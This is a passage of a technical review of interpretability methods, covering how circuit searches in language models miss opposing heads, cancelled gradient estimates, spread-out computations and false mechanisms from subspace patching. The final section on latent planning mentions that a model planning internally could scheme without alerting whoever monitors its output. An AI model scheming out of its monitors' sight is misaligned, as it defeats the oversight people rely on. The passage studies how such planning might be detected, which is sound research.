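Ablating every head did less harm than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

Corrupting all 144 heads makes the model give the same output as it does on the corrupted prompt, because only heads move information between positions and the last token is the same in both prompts. The entire effect of changing the names is therefore 3.68. Ablating only the circuit has an effect 1.07 larger, which shifts the output further towards "John" than replacing the names with three unrelated ones does.

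The 118 outside heads cause the overshoot, because they help while the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which no single head's INT score shows. In a simple chain like the "Nobel Peace" example, the second ablation would do no further harm, and the interaction would be only −1.44. The rest comes from the outside heads switching from helping to hurting.

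Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't trace how this happens. Some of the heads outside the circuit may promote any name in the sentence, and "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from "John", are part of the circuit, so they are missing too.

A group's loss therefore puts no upper limit on the losses of its parts. However, all three losses in the table are large enough that any sensible threshold would keep the groups. The experiment shows that strong opposition exists in a real model, but not that it would lead a search to discard a layer.

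### Opposition inside a single layer

Layer 9 of the same model shows how a search could discard a layer that matters. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' noising scores, the separate losses for its four circuit heads are +0.294 (9.9), +0.336 (9.7), −0.024 (9.0) and −0.473 (9.6), which add up to 0.133. If effects were additive and the other eight heads did nothing, a threshold of 0.2 would discard the layer with the two strongest name movers. The real loss from ablating layer 9 is probably larger, because heads 9.6 and 9.9 can partly replace each other, which makes their interaction positive.

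Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, provide a case with measurements at both levels. They studied Laya, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads that reads a text and scores several answer options. Each option consists of a name and a description. When they moved each name onto another option's description, a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned still picked the option with the right name on 66.9% of 320 questions, even though its description was now wrong. They looked for the source of this shortcut in several ways:

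- They blocked attention to an option's name from the token where the model scores that option, one layer at a time. Layer 16 had the largest effect, lowering the shortcut rate by 41.2 percentage points.
- They ablated each head separately. Layer 16 was among the five layers whose heads did most to promote the name, and also among the three whose heads worked most strongly against it.
- They ablated all the heads of one layer together. The shortcut rate fell by at least five points in layers 0, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 15, but not in layer 16.

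A search that kept only the layers whose ablation lowers the shortcut rate by five points would therefore have discarded layer 16. Khan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their results suggest a reason for it. The model reads names and descriptions in the same layers, and blocking attention to the description in layer 16 raises the shortcut rate. Ablating the whole layer removes the influence of both the name and the description, which may offset each other. It also removes everything else the layer's heads do, so this may not be the full explanation. The evidence comes from one unusual model and synthetic questions.

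Some published searches discard layers at this step. The search in *K-MSHC* (2025) ablates windows of adjacent layers and scores each layer by the smallest drop in performance among the windows that contain it. It then looks for heads only in the highest-scoring layers. Using the smallest drop adds to the risk of discarding a layer that matters, because a layer with a large effect of its own scores low if it shares even one window with layers that have opposing effects.

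A safer option is to use the coarse scores only to decide what to test first. Kramár and colleagues did this in two of the baselines they compared with attribution patching. They patched fixed blocks of components, then tested the members of the highest-scoring blocks individually before moving on to the rest. If the effects of a block's members cancel out, this search still finds those members, but late. It saves computation only if the researcher stops early, which can again leave those members untested. Both baselines also assume that the effect of patching a block is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

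### Heads that push against the answer

Opposition can also lead a search over single heads to discard important ones, if the search keeps only heads that help. The two negative name movers have some of the largest effects in the IOI circuit. Ablating head 11.10 raises the logit difference by 0.83, and head 10.7 has an even larger effect. A search that ranks heads by signed loss puts these two at the bottom.

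*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) studies subject-verb agreement ("Alice walks", but "Alice and Bob walk"). Africa ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the absolute size of their effects, then worked down the list and added a head only if it improved the circuit's accuracy. A strong negative head comes early in this list but is left out because it doesn't improve accuracy, and Africa acknowledges that the search may omit heads like the negative name movers.

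For singular names, the search found a circuit of 12 heads with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the full model. For plural subjects, it expanded the circuit to 23 heads but reached only 0.53, compared with the full model's 0.88. Missing negative heads, which oppose the right answer, probably explain little of this gap, since adding them would not usually raise accuracy. Africa instead suggests that the gap comes from MLPs, which the study left out, and from combinations of heads that a greedy search doesn't try.

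Leaving out negative heads does little harm if the aim is only to reproduce the behaviour, but it matters more for predicting what an intervention will do. For example, a circuit that omits head 10.7 cannot fully explain why the model still works without its name movers.

The obvious remedy is to keep components by the size of their effect, whatever its sign. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), another study of agreement, follows this rule. Its procedure starts with 21 neurons and removes three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose deletion changes the circuit's performance least. Because the direction of the change doesn't matter, neurons that strongly oppose agreement stay in the circuit.

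### Do models contain components that hold down a rival answer?

A search could miss an important part of how a model decides if the groups it discarded often contained components that suppress a competing answer. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, looked for such components and found none, despite finding much opposition.

Oskin splits the logit of a predicted token into contributions from individual neurons and attention channels (a channel is one dimension of a head's output). Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution. In the study's main model, which uses the GPT-2 small architecture, the ratio is twenty. The number of components that seem to matter therefore depends on how the researcher treats signs. In that model, the 53 strongest components supply 90% of the net contribution, but 23,971 are needed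 to reach 90% of the total when signs are ignored.

Oskin tested whether the opposition is specific to particular answers, using 100 pairs of passages per model. The two passages in a pair end in the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicts a different next token for each. If suppression determined the prediction, removing the components that suppress the other passage's token should make the model predict that token instead.

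The results don't fit that account. The loser's net contribution stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the winner beat it by a median of three to five logits because the winner's promoters fired more strongly. Removing eight of the winner's promoters changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the loser's suppressors made the loser win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that this would work equally well for any other token. Oskin concludes that the opposing contributions are mostly a by-product of carrying information between layers and keeping it organised.

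This is consistent with the evidence from IOI. Head 10.7 suppresses the winner, whereas Oskin looked for components that suppress the loser. The S-inhibition heads do suppress a loser, "John", but indirectly, by redirecting the name movers' attention. Measuring what each component writes directly to a logit captures little of that effect.

The ratio of seven to one is also weak evidence of how much the losses in a layer cancel, because patching compares two prompts and contributions that are the same in both drop out. But the study does suggest that much of the opposition in a discarded layer may be too diffuse to matter for any particular answer.

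Ranking components by the absolute size of their contributions, ignoring sign, also picks up more components whose removal disturbs the whole output. When Oskin removed the 16 components with the largest absolute contributions, the target's logit fell by 2.9 times the average change across the other tokens. When Oskin instead removed the 16 largest net contributors, it fell by 5.1 times that average.

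### Opposition across positions

A layer-first search tests each head at all positions together before it separates them, so it can miss a head that helps at one token and hurts at another. Most automated searches never separate the positions. They add up an edge's scores over all positions and keep or discard the edge at all of them.

Summing an edge's scores across tokens distorts the ranking in two ways. Positive and negative scores cancel, so an edge that scores +5 at one token and −5 at another totals 0. Many small scores can also outweigh one large score, so an edge that scores 1 at each of ten tokens totals 10 and outranks an edge that scores 8 at one token and 0 elsewhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, using attribution patching on edges.

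To test for cancellation, they ranked the edges once by summing the absolute scores over positions, and once by summing the signed scores within each prompt before taking the absolute value. To test for overestimation, they compared ranking by the sum of the absolute scores with ranking by only the largest absolute score. The table shows the share of top edges that differed between the two rankings in each test. The controls compare rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the prompts.

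| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Roughly one in six of the highest-ranked edges therefore depends on how the researcher combines positions. The combined scores are sums of separate estimates for each position. Patching a head at all positions in one run would also include interactions between positions, which could make the distortion larger or smaller.

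Haklay and colleagues' alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at every position. It also scores the connections attention makes between positions. For each pair of tokens, it estimates how a head's output changes when the query, key or value comes from the corrupted prompt, and how that change affects the answer.

This is straightforward when every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles. For more varied prompts, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and combine scores within each span. A language model can propose the spans and assign tokens to them, and does better when also given a measure of which tokens most affect the answer.

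The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones on the task of completing a range of years, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Part of the difference in size comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position. The comparison is therefore better evidence that PEAP leaves out unnecessary edges than that it recovers missing ones.

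Spans can bring back some of the original problem, since scores of opposite sign within a span still cancel. In the year task, one automatically generated set of spans grouped all four digits of the start year together. Small circuits found with this set were less faithful than small circuits found with spans that separated the first two digits from the last two.

Researchers can also search over positions first. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, starts with a circuit of positions, then removes heads, and finally removes edges. According to the paper, pruning edges from the start might have left less systematic patterns, which would be harder to interpret. But a circuit that is easier to interpret isn't necessarily more complete. Two opposing heads that connect the same pair of positions could still hide each other's effects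 at the first step.

### Cancellation in gradient estimates

Attribution patching scores every component from the start, but effects can still cancel within a single component. A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose these are +10 and −9, for a true total of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which makes the component look ten times less important than it is.

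This is one of two kinds of false negative that Kramár and colleagues found in attribution patching. The other is saturation. When an attention weight is near 0 or 1, its gradient is close to zero, so attribution patching can miss a key or query even if substituting its full corrupted value would change the weight a lot.

The improved method, AtP*, corrects for saturation and cancellation separately. For saturation, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it uses a step called GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and combines the absolute values.

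Suppose the component above is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. AtP* adds the twelve estimates to get 11, then divides by 11, one less than the number of layers, to get 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the estimate is now large enough that the component is no longer hidden.

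Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for the country of a city. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among the neurons. They highlight three of these neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden it.

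GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs. For larger sets of prompts, they recommend only the saturation fix for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that fixes like AtP* are incomplete because they correct for curvature at the component, while most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This criticism applies more to the saturation fix than to GradDrop, because GradDrop changes how the estimate treats later layers. The study leaves AtP* out of its main comparison because the two methods score different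 units, so it doesn't show which one misses fewer components.

The study's correction adds a second-order term that accounts for the network's curvature. To decide where to apply it, the study divides the size of this term by the size of the original estimate. The ratio is large when the estimate is near zero but the correction is sizeable, which cancellation can produce. The ratio flagged head 4.11, and the correction moved that head up to 12th place, much closer to its true rank. On IOI in GPT-2, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18.07% to 2.97%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, a single step raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while five steps lowered it to 18.03%.

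A few components may cause most of the error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components account for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Other methods change the gradient itself. RelP, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), replaces it with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. But in the example above, even a perfect estimate of the total effect would be 1, which would not reveal the +10 and −9 that add up to it.

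Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* only on small components and left whole layers to future work, since larger changes are less likely to have linear effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient-based estimates of layers' effects with the true effects in two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not significant. A researcher who used gradients to choose layers in π0.5 would be choosing almost at random.

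### How often does a layer hide opposing parts?

Nobody appears to have measured this across a range of models and tasks. A simple test would be to ablate all the heads in a layer together, then ablate each head on its own, totaling the helpful and harmful effects separately. A layer-first search would wrongly discard a layer with a small joint effect but two large totals. Testing every layer of GPT-2 small takes 12 + 144 = 156 runs per prompt pair.

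Khan and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they scored single heads by the difference between two options' scores and whole layers by the shortcut rate, so the results aren't directly comparable. Results from small models also may not carry over to larger ones, because a layer with 64 heads has more room for opposing effects than one with 12, and an MLP block with thousands of neurons has even more.

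## What if a computation is spread over many components or cuts across them?

A search can fail even when no effects cancel and no component has a backup. The computation may be spread over many components, each contributing too little to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold can recover such a mechanism, but it requires more tests. The computation may also take place in a direction in the residual stream, a group of neurons or a pattern in the weights, rather than in a layer or head. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in that case, because the search is testing the wrong units.

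### Which layers write a wrong sign?

Language models sometimes get a calculation wrong because they write a single wrong plus or minus sign, even though they do the rest of the arithmetic correctly. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for the parts of the network that write the sign. They studied five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

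They fed each model its own written solution token by token, and measured or intervened only at the point where it writes the sign. At every layer, they converted the residual stream into logits and calculated the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. In 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear final lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Correct signs followed the same pattern, except in Gemma-3-27B on determinants.

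Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to test, then fixed their predictions before scoring the interventions on 2,253 new ones. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 held.

No single component accounted for the sign. Zeroing candidate attention heads one at a time lowered the lead by at most 0.46. To test the MLP layers, Agarwal and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separates plus from minus, then removed one layer's contribution along it. This had almost no effect except at the last important layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Ablating five late layers together had a much larger effect, lowering the lead by 4.25 in Llama on determinants, 7.09 in Llama on integration by parts, and 2.52 in Qwen-2.5-72B on determinants. Each drop was larger than the drops from all 40 random five-layer control sets. A search that tests MLP layers one at a time would therefore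 miss most of this mechanism.

In Phi-4, the smallest of the five, even the joint ablation had almost no effect. The contributions to the sign are spread almost evenly over about 15 late layers, and the median lead on determinant errors is 17.8. If 15 layers shared that lead equally, each would contribute about 1.2, or 7%, and a search with a 10% threshold would discard them all.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Phi-4 writes the sign redundantly. But when they ablated the 15 layers with the largest contributions all at once, the lead fell by only 1.34, less than 10%. Redundancy among those layers alone can't explain this, because ablating them all should then have removed the sign. Something else must supply the rest of the lead or compensate for the loss. Attention is a plausible candidate, because the lead fell much further when they subtracted the sign direction at the chosen MLPs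 and also zeroed some of the attention, though the sign still didn't flip.

### An intervention that works in four models out of five

Agarwal and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by subtracting the sign direction at the chosen layers, at three strengths, wherever the model had wrongly written a minus. At the highest strength, the share of new errors that flipped to a plus ranged from 4% in Phi-4 on both tasks to 93% (13 of 14) in Llama on integration by parts. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases, so general disruption doesn't explain the successes.

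The direction seems to represent a minus sign rather than a mistake. On determinants, the same subtraction made 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs wrong, but none of its 72 correct plus signs. A high success rate therefore shows that the researchers can control how a model writes signs, but not that they have found what distinguishes an error from a correct answer.

Phi-4 was the least steerable model even though it was the best localized by Agarwal and colleagues' measure, with 97% and 100% of its errors peaking late. That measure is a poor guide to how many layers contribute to the lead, because the lead accumulates in the residual stream and can peak near the end whether two layers built it or fifteen. Phi-4's sign is localized in depth but not confined to a few components.

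It is less clear why Phi-4 resists. A large lead takes a large push to overturn, however many layers produced it, and adjusting the strength for each case still flipped only about half of them. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that layers that always push towards a minus yield to the intervention, while layers that amplify whichever sign is already ahead resist it. Their results don't fit this well. Llama's last important layer is a pure amplifier, yet the intervention flipped 81% of Llama's errors on integration by parts (pooling old and new cases), compared with 37% in Qwen, which has the clearest fixed push towards minus.

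Finding where a model performs a computation doesn't always show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, didn't predict where editing a model's weights would succeed. Agarwal and colleagues extend that result from weights to activations.

### Heads that share keys and values

The number of heads a behaviour seems to need also depends on how the model's attention is built. In the Pythia models, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 models use grouped query attention, in which several query heads compute their own attention weights but share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Each key-value head serves six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the 0.5B and 7B versions.

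*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares the two families. Venkatesh scored each head by the damage from ablating it, then ablated heads in greedy order until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
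| Continuing a repeated random sequence | cannot do the task, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that every model in the family knows | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen2.5 model on facts, the paper also gives a figure of eight.)

Venkatesh concludes that grouped query attention concentrates circuits. On the same task, Venkatesh ablated six value vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and 28 query heads in Pythia-6.9B, but part of this difference comes from what counts as one ablation. Zeroing a shared value vector affects every query head that reads it, so the six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could affect up to 42 query heads, more than were ablated in Pythia-6.9B.

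This can't explain the gap on facts, where one ablation in Qwen2.5 affects at most seven query heads. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, however, the critical head is in the first layer for both IOI and facts. It may process the input in a way that almost any task needs. If so, it is a bottleneck for the whole model, and we learn little about either circuit from it. Venkatesh showed that ablating a random head in a middle layer doesn't harm IOI, but this control doesn't test whether the first-layer head matters only for particular tasks. The families also differ in their training data and tokenizers, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so only matched models trained with and without sharing could isolate the effect of the architecture.

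When query heads share keys and values, the choice of intervention determines whether a search tests one head or several. Replacing one query head's output tests only that head, while zeroing the shared values tests every head in the group. Heads with opposing effects can then cancel out, so the search can miss them, as it can when it tests a whole layer.

The result can also depend on the choice of prompts. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models recall, but only 4 on the full set of 357 facts that it recalls, which includes harder ones. Ablating layer 16 removed all of its accuracy on the full set, while ablating any single layer removed no more than 30% on the shared set. A layer-first search of the same model could therefore find a bottleneck with one set of facts and a computation spread across layers with the other.

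### Directions that don't line up with neurons

Most searches go no finer than heads and neurons, but a network may represent a concept as a direction that combines several neurons. According to the theory of superposition, networks do this to store more concepts than they have neurons. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere slightly, but the interference is tolerable if few concepts are active at once.

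Suppose two neurons store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart:

- concept 1 is (1, 0);
- concept 2 is (−1/2, √3/2);
- concept 3 is (−1/2, −√3/2).

A later layer reads each concept by measuring how far the activation extends in that concept's direction. Zeroing the first neuron removes all of concept 1 and a quarter of each of the others. Zeroing the second doesn't affect concept 1 but removes three-quarters of concepts 2 and 3. Removing concept 2's direction would isolate it, but zeroing either neuron alone does not. A search could therefore correctly keep the layer that contains both neurons and then go wrong at the last step, when it tests them individually.

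Anthropic (2023) gave a related reason for treating the neuron as an unnatural unit. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

A computation can also be spread over several attention heads. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) groups several heads in GPT-2 small into a "contextual circuit" that gives later neurons a summary of the surrounding text. One neuron uses this summary to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. The neuron responds to the heads' combined output, so testing the heads one at a time could make each look unimportant.

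### Weight patterns inside a head

A single head can contain several patterns that do different things. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows this in small attention-only transformers. In the simplest task, the model sees pairs of tokens such as "ab" and "gh", then a lone "g", and must answer "h".

Musat and colleagues describe the weights as a sum of elementary actions, such as attending to the previous position. Under several simplifying assumptions about the data and architecture, they prove that a model whose weights start out as such a sum keeps that form throughout training. In a model with two layers of one head each, there are 28 possible actions, and training concentrates on four of them:

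- the first head attends to the previous token;
- the second head looks for an earlier copy of the current token, using what the first head wrote;
- the output matrix reads the token that the second head retrieved;
- the output matrix also maps the current token directly to a partner memorised during training.

The first three together produce an answer from the context, and the fourth produces one from memory, so two mechanisms share one output matrix. Ablating the whole matrix would break both, but Musat and colleagues could ablate the actions separately and confirm that each mechanism works without the other.

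They then used the method to find circuits in deeper models trained on a harder task that requires following two links in a row. They ablated every action that didn't affect performance and examined the rest. The heads relied on more than the minimum needed to follow the links. A few "aiding" patterns slightly raised accuracy by drawing attention away from irrelevant tokens.

A head-level search would keep these heads, because their main function is essential, but it couldn't separate the main pattern from the aiding ones. Separating them would require masking parts of the model at several levels of granularity. The aiding patterns made only a marginal difference in these models, so missing them would matter little if the aim were to reproduce the behaviour. The evidence comes from tiny models and artificial tasks, and larger models may divide functions among their heads differently.

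### Can patching a direction create a false mechanism?

If the real units are directions, we can search for directions, but patching along a direction changes only part of an activation. This can make the model produce the expected answer by a route it never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden units. In a numerical version of their example, an input x gives h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the output always equals h₃.

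When the network runs on x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. We then patch in the direction that gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂, using its value from a run on x = 3. The patch raises the sum of these two units from 1 to 3 by adding 1 to each, so the hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch appears to succeed completely only because it activates h₂, which no ordinary input does.

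Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no influence on the output, here h₁, and patch what remains. In this example the effect disappears, because h₂ is 0 in both runs. The second is to compare how much the two parts vary across ordinary inputs. Here only h₁ varies.

A part can also have a larger effect than the whole. Patching h₁ and h₂ together in full changes nothing, but patching only the direction above changes the output by +2, and patching the direction at right angles to it, which raises h₁ and lowers h₂, changes it by −2. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that such effects add up to the effect of the whole when the network's response is close to linear. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. The paper cites a case on IOI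 in which patching Makelov and colleagues' direction scored 46.7%, while patching the whole activation scored −8%.

The same arithmetic appears in layer A of the five-layer example, where one head is worth +2 and the whole layer is worth 0. Both heads in that layer really contribute, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole without the mechanism being false. A better test is whether the part that produces the effect is ever active on ordinary inputs.

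The risk is greater when a method is trained to find directions with large effects. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one or more directions that, when patched, produce the answer the researcher wants. On a published benchmark, DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of this gap to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. At the last state before the logits, patching everything has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. In one small Qwen model that read film reviews, DAS moved the output three times as far as that. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the prompt, the excess mostly disappeared across fourteen models.

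### How common are false mechanisms?

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed Makelov and colleagues' interpretation in a 2024 reply, partly over how often such cases arise in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes another way such a case can arise. Two parts of an activation always cancel each other, and patching only one stops them from cancelling. This is unlikely in practical models, according to the paper, because the network would need two sets of weights that are exact multiples of each other.

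Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding false routes to four real models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added units that stayed inactive on every test prompt and activated only if an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. They then switched these units off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task where the model must choose "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted routes, as long as those routes drove individual neurons outside their usual range. Rejecting patched activations that lie far from real ones did worse than chance as a safeguard on this task, with either of two common distance measures. Holding later neurons within their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better.

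Liu and Chen then applied that test to the unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for subject-verb agreement when they barred DAS from the directions known to carry the real signal. These figures are probably underestimates, because the test is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual. The results still suggest that false mechanisms are rare in ordinary use, at least in the smaller models, and that the risk of finding one grows when a method searches hard for an effect without access to its real source.

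It therefore helps to choose directions by a criterion other than their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides an activation into parts that depend on one another as little as possible before patching them. It also follows Makelov and colleagues' advice to patch at bottlenecks such as the residual stream.

### What if most neurons have one job?

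Researchers would have less need to search for directions if neurons were good units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they are, and that the best-known evidence for superposition in image models was misread. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

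*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons output as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron would look polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, which have little in common, but its output is the same in both cases.

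If these findings hold up, they remove one objection to the last step of a coarse-to-fine search. A researcher who has kept the right MLP block could test its neurons directly and expect to understand most of those that pass. The researcher would have less reason to train a method to find directions, and so would run less risk of activating a dormant route. But the findings concern neurons in MLP blocks, so they don't show whether an attention head does one thing or several.

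They also don't solve the problem of a computation spread thinly over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A search that compares each neuron's effect with a threshold could discard all of them, however easy they are to interpret. A neuron with a clear role can still have a backup, or cancel out another neuron in the same block before the search has looked inside the block.

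Larger models seem to use more neurons on each token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied a model that sends each token through a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% increase. Across the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

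These counts cover everything that goes into predicting ordinary text, so any one behaviour could involve far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai also credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful.

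## Could the search miss latent planning?

Latent planning is internal computation about a later output that shapes what a model writes before that output. A model writing a couplet, for example, might choose the final rhyme first and then the words that lead up to it. The finished text wouldn't show whether the model had planned this way. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, treat this as a safety question because a model that plans internally could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its output.

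A coarse-to-fine search can find a plan if a few components carry it and each has a measurable effect of its own. In the open model where researchers have traced a plan most closely, no single attention head had a measurable effect of its own.

### Decodable information and working plans

Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from another model's activations. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies one just before a model writes "a" or "an". In the late layers, the probe's top five predictions for the word after the article included the correct word about 90% of the time, far more often than at random positions.

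Probes can also recover longer stretches of text. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the next paragraph from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a paragraph break. The reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as the text the model wrote when given only that paragraph's first five tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues count any such information about the next paragraph as planning, but they acknowledge that a complex probe may infer a plan that isn't there and that a probe's failure doesn't rule a plan out.

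*Before the Choice* (2026) explains why a successful probe is hard to interpret. The activations may encode general facts about the situation that imply the future, the model may have worked out the consequences of its options, or the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one of these can be true.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require causal evidence. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

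- forward planning, where the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later;
- backward planning, where it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word or concept.

If a model is continuing the series 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe that can predict its next ten numbers doesn't show that the model meets either condition. Backward planning is the harder condition to meet. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that may be why it writes "Austin" two tokens later. But the representation doesn't shape the word in between, because the model would write "is" next anyway.

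A search by patching measures only whether the model uses information. If a probe succeeds at a position but patching there has no effect, discarding the position is correct, provided the model really doesn't use the information there.

### How good is the evidence that language models plan?

The first causal evidence came from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (directions in the activations) representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the line end with an unrelated word, such as "green", by injecting it. The rest of the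 line changed along with its last word, so the result supports backward planning too, although it rests on a few examples from one closed model.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, then added the difference at a single token at the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without it, except in two of the weakest models.

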